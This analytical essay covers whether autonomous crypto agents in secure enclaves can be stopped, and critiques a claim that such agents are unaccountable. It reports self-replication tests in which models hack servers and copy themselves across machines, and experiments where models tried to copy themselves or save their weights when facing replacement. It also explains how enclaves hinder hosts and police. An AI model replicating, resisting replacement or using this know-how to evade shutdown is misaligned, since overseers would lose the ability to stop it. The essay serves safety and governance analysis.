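The 2 per cent is an invented figure, but it is not unreasonably high for this industry. NEAR, for example, stopped maintaining its Shade Agents framework about two months after releasing the redesign. On these assumptions, an agent with enough money for 78 years would most likely break down within a year. It might not stop completely, because its program could keep renewing the hosting every month while every request to the model failed, spending the agent's savings without doing any useful work.

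In either case, someone could capture the agent even when it isn't running. An idle agent's Twitter account still has its followers, and phone companies reassign numbers that nobody pays for. A stranger who received the departed operator's number might pass the account's recovery checks and post in the agent's name. A thief who found the operator's key for approving new code could also take the wallet.

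An ordinary agent with an absent operator will most likely stop within weeks because nobody pays for it. An agent with its own income and a program for spending it could continue for months, or for years if its suppliers change little. Spore.fun's survivor is poor evidence that an agent can last that long unattended, because its developers were still around in May 2025.

According to Hu and colleagues, Truth Terminal's creator, Andy Ayrey, considered guarding against its abandonment by setting up a charitable trust to own the AI's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. Trustees could renew a phone number, choose a new model when the old one is retired, and pay the host if the agent's income stopped. But they would need much of the access that self-custody takes away from an operator, and the agent's followers would have to trust them with it.

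## Whether an agent that cannot be seized can still be stopped

Suppose an agent on dstack began by trading cryptocurrency on behalf of its Twitter followers, and its developer has since disappeared. The agent now promises new customers 5 per cent a week, takes their deposits in USDC, and uses them to pay earlier customers. Its wallet key exists only in enclaves. Several companies and people could still interfere with the agent, but the enclave hinders some of them much more than others.

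### The machine and its keys

The host can switch the machine off at any moment. A victim who wants the agent stopped first has to find the host, because the agent's Twitter account and wallet address don't reveal where it runs. Attestation can help by leaving records that an ordinary fraudster's server does not. The attestation quote identifies the processor, and the governance contract may list the machines that can receive the agent's keys.

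The enclave limits what the host and police can learn and recover. On an ordinary server, the host could confirm a complaint by looking through the memory, and police could copy the disk, find the wallet key and move the remaining money to an account for the victims. With an enclave, the host has to rely on outside evidence, such as victims' messages and the public record of payments, and police who take the machine away get an encrypted disk. Switching the machine off may also destroy evidence that existed only in memory. Police might be able to read the key using the hardware attacks of 2025, but only while the agent was running.

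The key service can withhold the agent's keys the next time the agent starts. A running copy already has them, so this has no effect until that copy restarts or moves. If the host acts first and the developer has turned off dstack's machine check, somebody could start the agent elsewhere before the key service withholds the keys.

Phala's key service follows the agent's own contract. To cut off one agent without the owner's consent, Phala would presumably have to change the service or withdraw approval of the dstack operating system version the agent uses. Withdrawing approval would also prevent every other agent on that version from restarting.

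The owner of the governance contract can act more precisely by removing the agent's code from the approved list. On dstack this blocks future starts, and with a Shade agent it also blocks the next payment. The owner could also approve a replacement version that pays the victims back, but the same power would let a dishonest owner empty the wallet. If the developer has verifiably given up that power, as investors in an "unruggable" agent would want, nobody can approve a version that compensates the victims.

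Intel could revoke the certificate for the machine's attestation key. Anyone who checks Intel's revocation lists would then reject new quotes from that machine, but the agent would keep running, because a processor does not need Intel's approval to execute a program. Revocation is a reasonable response to a broken chip but a poor one to a deceptive program, because the certificate identifies the processor rather than the program. Revoking it would also affect every other customer with an enclave on the machine, and the same agent could get a valid quote on a different processor.

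### Services outside the enclave

If the agent uses a commercial model, its prompts leave the enclave and the supplier may be able to read them. The supplier could then see fraud that the enclave hides from the host and close the agent's account. Hu and colleagues point out that open-weight models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen weaken this control because anyone can download and run them. They also cite research in which a few hours of extra training removed an open model's safety restrictions.

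The agent might not lose much ability by switching to an open model. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind proprietary ones. But the agent's program would have to include a way to switch.

Twitter can suspend the agent's account, as it could have suspended TEE_HEE's. This would cut the agent off from most new customers, though people who already had its wallet address could still send it money.

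Stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's coins without its key. Circle, which issues USDC, can block an address in the token's contract, and the USDC there can then no longer move, even with a valid signature. Tether, which issues USDT, can also destroy blocked coins and issue new ones to victims, which comes close to confiscation. The enclave doesn't prevent any of this. But an issuer will usually want a request from the authorities first, which takes time, and nobody can block ether this way because it has no issuer.

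### The case that nobody can end such an agent

Hu and Rong argue that interventions of this kind stop working as agents move onto decentralised systems. They begin by asking who can decisively intervene when a system must stop. In an ordinary data centre, the cloud company can terminate the virtual machine, a platform can suspend the account, and a regulator can order either of them to act. An agent there may be highly autonomous, meaning it acts without supervision, but it is not sovereign, because these companies can still shut it down. A simple program with fixed rules could be sovereign without being very autonomous if it ran on a system that nobody could interrupt.

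They describe six layers beneath and including the agent, and give a reason why nobody at each layer answers for what the agent does.

| Layer | Who operates it | Why they do not answer for the agent, according to Hu and Rong |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and data centres | Telecommunications companies and other owners | They carry encrypted traffic without regard to its content |
| Internet routing | Internet providers | They route data by address and cannot judge its purpose |
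| Blockchain | Validators | They must process every valid transaction or face penalties |
| Hosting network | Owners who rent out machines for tokens | They cannot see what runs in an enclave |
| Enclave | Chipmakers | They designed it so that even they cannot look inside |
| Agent | Nobody | A program is not a legal person and cannot be sued or punished |

Hu and Rong write that accountability "systematically evaporates" from one layer of an agent to the next. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar "problem of many hands" in large organisations, where so many officials contribute to a decision that none seems responsible for it. An investigator can at least follow an organisation's chain of command, but Hu and Rong argue that an agent's layers may have no such chain, because independent people built and run each one.

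The usual forms of oversight are also harder to apply. An auditor can't inspect an encrypted enclave. Launching the agent requires no approval, so a regulator has no chance to demand a safety assessment first. A court could punish the developer who launched the agent, but the developer might be unable to stop it. The agent may also run in several countries, so no single court has authority over all of it.

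### Doubtful premises

The claim about validators is wrong for Ethereum, where one validator proposes each block and the rules do not require it to include any particular transaction. Validators face penalties for other conduct, such as proposing two conflicting blocks or failing to vote. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. For several months afterwards, most new Ethereum blocks passed through intermediaries that left out Tornado Cash transactions.

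Those refusals delayed payments but did not prevent them, because other validators still included them. If a share *c* of validators leave out the agent's transactions, the average wait is:

`1 / (1 − c) blocks`

If 80 per cent of validators refuse to include the agent's payments, a payment waits about five blocks, or one minute. To exclude its payments permanently, a majority would also have to reject every block that contained one, which is a much more drastic step. Validators can therefore refuse, contrary to what Hu and Rong claim, but on a large network a refusal by most of them might hardly inconvenience the agent.

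Hu and Rong also assume that anyone can deploy a program on these networks without permission, so that somebody can always restart an agent elsewhere. But enclave networks have become more selective about their hosts since the 2025 attacks, and each approved host can refuse a customer. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a whole network may also run in one company's cloud. A government could order that company to switch off certain machines, and the company could comply without breaking an enclave or involving the chipmaker.

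The argument also assumes too quickly that a host that cannot see inside an enclave cannot obey an order. A host may be unable to follow an order to remove all fraudulent agents, but it can follow one that names a machine. Hu and Rong compare cable companies to highway authorities, which aren't responsible for where drivers go. A highway authority can still close a road when the police ask. A host may also be able to recognize some fraudulent agents. If it requires an attestation quote before accepting a program, it can compare the program's measurement with those of agents known to commit fraud, though a new version of an agent would have a different measurement.

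Hu and Rong's definition of sovereignty concerns what a single party can do alone. They accept that several parties could act together, and that an agent's need for money and computing gives others power over it. These concessions weaken their claim considerably. Ordinary fraud investigations already involve a bank, a phone company and a hosting company, and this does not make fraudsters unstoppable.

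Their case is strongest when an agent runs an open model in enclaves, keeps its money in ether and has hosts in several countries, and its developer has given up control of the governance contract. No supplier could stop every copy, and punishing the developer would not help. Investigators would have to find the copies one at a time, perhaps while new ones were starting.

### Finding copies faster than they appear

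A simple model shows how much this depends on speed. Let N₀ be the number of copies at the start, *s* the share that authorities stop each day, and *r* the number of new copies each existing copy produces per day. The expected number after *t* days is:

`N(t) = N₀ × (1 − s + r)^t`

The number of copies falls if *s* is larger than *r* and rises if *s* is smaller. The table starts from ten copies. Its values for *s* and *r* are invented because nobody has measured them for a real agent.

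| Situation | s | r | Expected copies after 30 days | First day below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find copies easily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 22 |
| Concealment halves the share they stop | 0.15 | 0.20 | 43 | Never |
| Same concealment, but half as many new copies | 0.15 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 45 |
| Same concealment, but no new copies | 0.15 | 0 | 0.08 | 15 |

Enclaves could lower *s* because hosts cannot recognise the agent by inspecting their machines. They could also lower *r*, because a copy that needs the original wallet key must present a quote to the key service, and a contract owner who withdraws approval can bring the number of such copies close to zero. In the last row, this is enough to eliminate the agent even though investigators find only 15 per cent of the copies each day. Somebody could still run the same public code with a new wallet, but that copy would have none of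 the original's money.

Stopping the agent takes longer if investigators start late. If nobody notices it for ten days and *r* is 0.2, ten copies become 62. If investigators then stop 30 per cent a day, they need another 40 days to bring the expected number of copies below one.

The expected number also does not show the chance that at least one copy is still running, which could be as high as 42 per cent after 30 days in the first row. The formula leaves out limits on growth, such as the agent's money and the supply of willing hosts. It also assumes that *s* is a steady rate, though many copies may share a supplier. If all of them use the same model account, the supplier can disable them in one afternoon.

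### Whether a model could make the copies itself

In these examples, people might be starting the copies because they profit from the agent or want to keep it running. An agent that could install itself on computers it rented or broke into would be harder to stop. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, described this threat in 2024. It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of danger, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

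AISI has used a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the separate skills involved. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves onto a machine and staying there.

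These scores overstate the chance of completing the whole process. If it had four stages and a model succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, independently, the chance of getting through all four would be:

`0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13`

The agent would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of any model trying without being told to. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), also stressed that the tests were controlled.

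By May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had tested the whole process at once. They instructed models to break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a working language model and its agent software there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release their models' weights, so their models installed a copy of Qwen, an open model, instead of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, up from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Over a similar period, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, copied itself in 33 per cent of its runs.

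Excluding refusals greatly raises the success rates of some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if those count as failures. Opus 4.6 refused in four of its 40 runs, so its rate falls only to about 73 per cent.

One test used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. After one instruction, the agent on the first machine installed itself on the second, and each new copy did the same on the next machine. The agent reached the fourth machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no further human help, and the researchers then ended the test. Every copy ran its own model, so a model supplier could not have stopped any of them.

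These results are weak evidence about the chance of success against a well-defended computer. Each target had one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, no defences and the right hardware, and the agent did not have to search the internet to find the target. The researchers were also measuring ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models did try to copy themselves. In one, more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when given access to a group of servers and put under operational pressure. In another, some tried to save their weights after learning that their developers planned to replace them. Because these tests put models under unusual pressure, they do not contradict AISI's report that it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on that report.

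Success rates rose so steeply between model generations that figures from 2025 probably understate what current systems can do. In a 2026 study quoted in Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR predicts a substantial increase in the "plausible robustness of rogue deployments" within months. Meanwhile, according to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped replication from the capabilities that trigger a particular level of safeguards, and OpenAI no longer uses it to decide whether to release a model.

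None of Palisade's copies ran in an enclave. The owner of a hijacked server can usually inspect and delete the intruder's files. To hide from its host, a copy would normally have to run on a machine with enclave hardware, where the host expects payment and keeps customer records. Compared with a copy on a hijacked server, it would be better hidden but more dependent on suppliers who could cut it off. AISI's tests suggest that models are getting better at obtaining money and renting computers, which such a copy would need to do.

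### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American policy institute RAND, assumes a much more dangerous AI than the one in the fraud example. It is likely to spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. He considers three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

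The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Metal walls could weaken the pulse inside a building tenfold, and data centres may well have suitable shielding. The attack could destroy power grids that people need while leaving the AI running, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

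A global internet shutdown would make it harder for the AI's copies to spread and coordinate, but the internet's many alternative routes make it difficult to shut down, and losing it would cripple essential services. The third response is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the copies or compete with them for computing resources. These programs are still speculative, and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three responses is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan together before a crisis.

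This pessimism does not apply to the fraudulent agent. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, but those measures would stop an agent on a few known machines. Another RAND paper, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments improve the protection of model weights. That would make it harder for an advanced model to escape with its own weights, but it would not affect an agent that uses a model anyone can download.

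Officials would also have to know whose agent they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. An enclave could make this harder by hiding the agent's instructions and memory, although its attestation quote might still identify the code and the processor.

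*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing a rogue AI from eliminating it. Containment means attacking what the AI depends on, including data centres, networks and electricity, to stop it acting freely. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may have left inactive copies on other devices that could restart when the authorities relax their measures.

In the copy model, an early success could be reversed quickly. With *s* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.2, ten copies fall to about two after 15 days. If investigators then assume they have succeeded and stop looking, the number returns to ten in nine days.

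Gruetzemacher recommends preparing differently for accidents and for deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as many agents competing for resources faster than people can follow, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. He argues that people could install these now with fairly little political difficulty. An AI that actively resists would adapt to a fixed mechanism, so officials would need a planned series of increasingly severe measures.

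### A right to stop without a right to take

On dstack, the owner who can stop an agent from restarting can also take its money. Hu and Rong observe that builders of decentralised systems tend to treat any way to intervene as a vulnerability, which they call a design choice rather than a technical necessity. A developer could let certain people stop the agent without letting them change its code or spend its funds.

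One way to stop the agent is to set an expiry date, a block after which the contract rejects its payment requests unless named people renew its permission. An abandoned agent would then lose access to its money even if nobody noticed it was misbehaving. TEE_HEE's timed release also had a fixed date, but it gave its makers control of the accounts instead of stopping the agent.

Someone who steals the renewal key cannot spend the agent's money but can keep renewing a harmful agent. The people entitled to renew the agent can demand a fee for it. The contract also has to specify where the money goes when the agent expires. If it goes to the people who renew, they can seize it by letting the agent expire, which gives them a reason to do so. If it stays frozen, customers lose their deposits. Returning each deposit to its sender avoids both problems, provided that the contract itself records the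 deposits, because a record kept by the agent could contain false entries.

A contract can also let a group remove code from the approved list without letting it add any. This works best if the agent has to request each payment from the contract, as a Shade worker does. An attacker who gained this power could not obtain the agent's key, but could threaten to freeze its money. The threat would be most serious if nobody could approve code again, because the money could then stay frozen permanently. If somebody could, the attacker could stop the agent to create an emergency, then offer a replacement with a hidden flaw and hope the owners approve it in a hurry.

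A temporary pause does less damage if misused. Suppose any *k* of five people can pause an agent's payments. As in the earlier comparison of key-sharing schemes, the table assumes that each person has a 0.05 chance of being compromised by an attacker and a 0.1 chance of being unavailable.

| Signers needed | Attacker can pause the agent | Too few signers are available in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
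| 1 of 5 | 0.23 | 0.00001 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00003 | 0.08 |

It is sensible to require three or four signatures to approve new code, because a mistaken approval could lose everything in the wallet. Two may be enough to pause the agent, because the owner can recover from a wrongful pause. An attacker would succeed more often in forcing a pause with this lower threshold, but could not steal anything directly by doing so.

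An attacker who knows that a trading agent needs to sell could still profit by pausing it while the price falls and betting on the fall. An attacker could also keep the agent frozen with repeated pauses and demand a ransom. The contract can limit both attacks by ending each pause after, say, 72 hours and preventing the same signers from starting another for a week. But an honest group would then have only 72 hours to find a permanent remedy, such as persuading the host to switch the machine off.

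Even if a contract stops payments, the fraudulent agent could go on recruiting customers on Twitter, and their deposits would pile up in the frozen account. To prevent this, the agent's program would have to check the contract regularly and stop posting during a pause. A company that supplies the agent's blockchain data could hide the pause, so the program should also stop posting if it cannot get recent data that it can verify. This rule gives the host no new power, since the host can already switch the agent off, but a failure at the data company could stop an honest agent from posting.

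All these designs depend on the developer including them before launch, and a developer planning a fraud would leave them out. But a host, key service or exchange could publish a list of agent programs that can be paused, and accept only customers whose attestation quote shows that they run one of those programs. Suppliers could then confirm that somebody can stop the agent, using the same check that lets investors confirm that the developer cannot take the money. A developer who refused would have to find suppliers that don't require the check.
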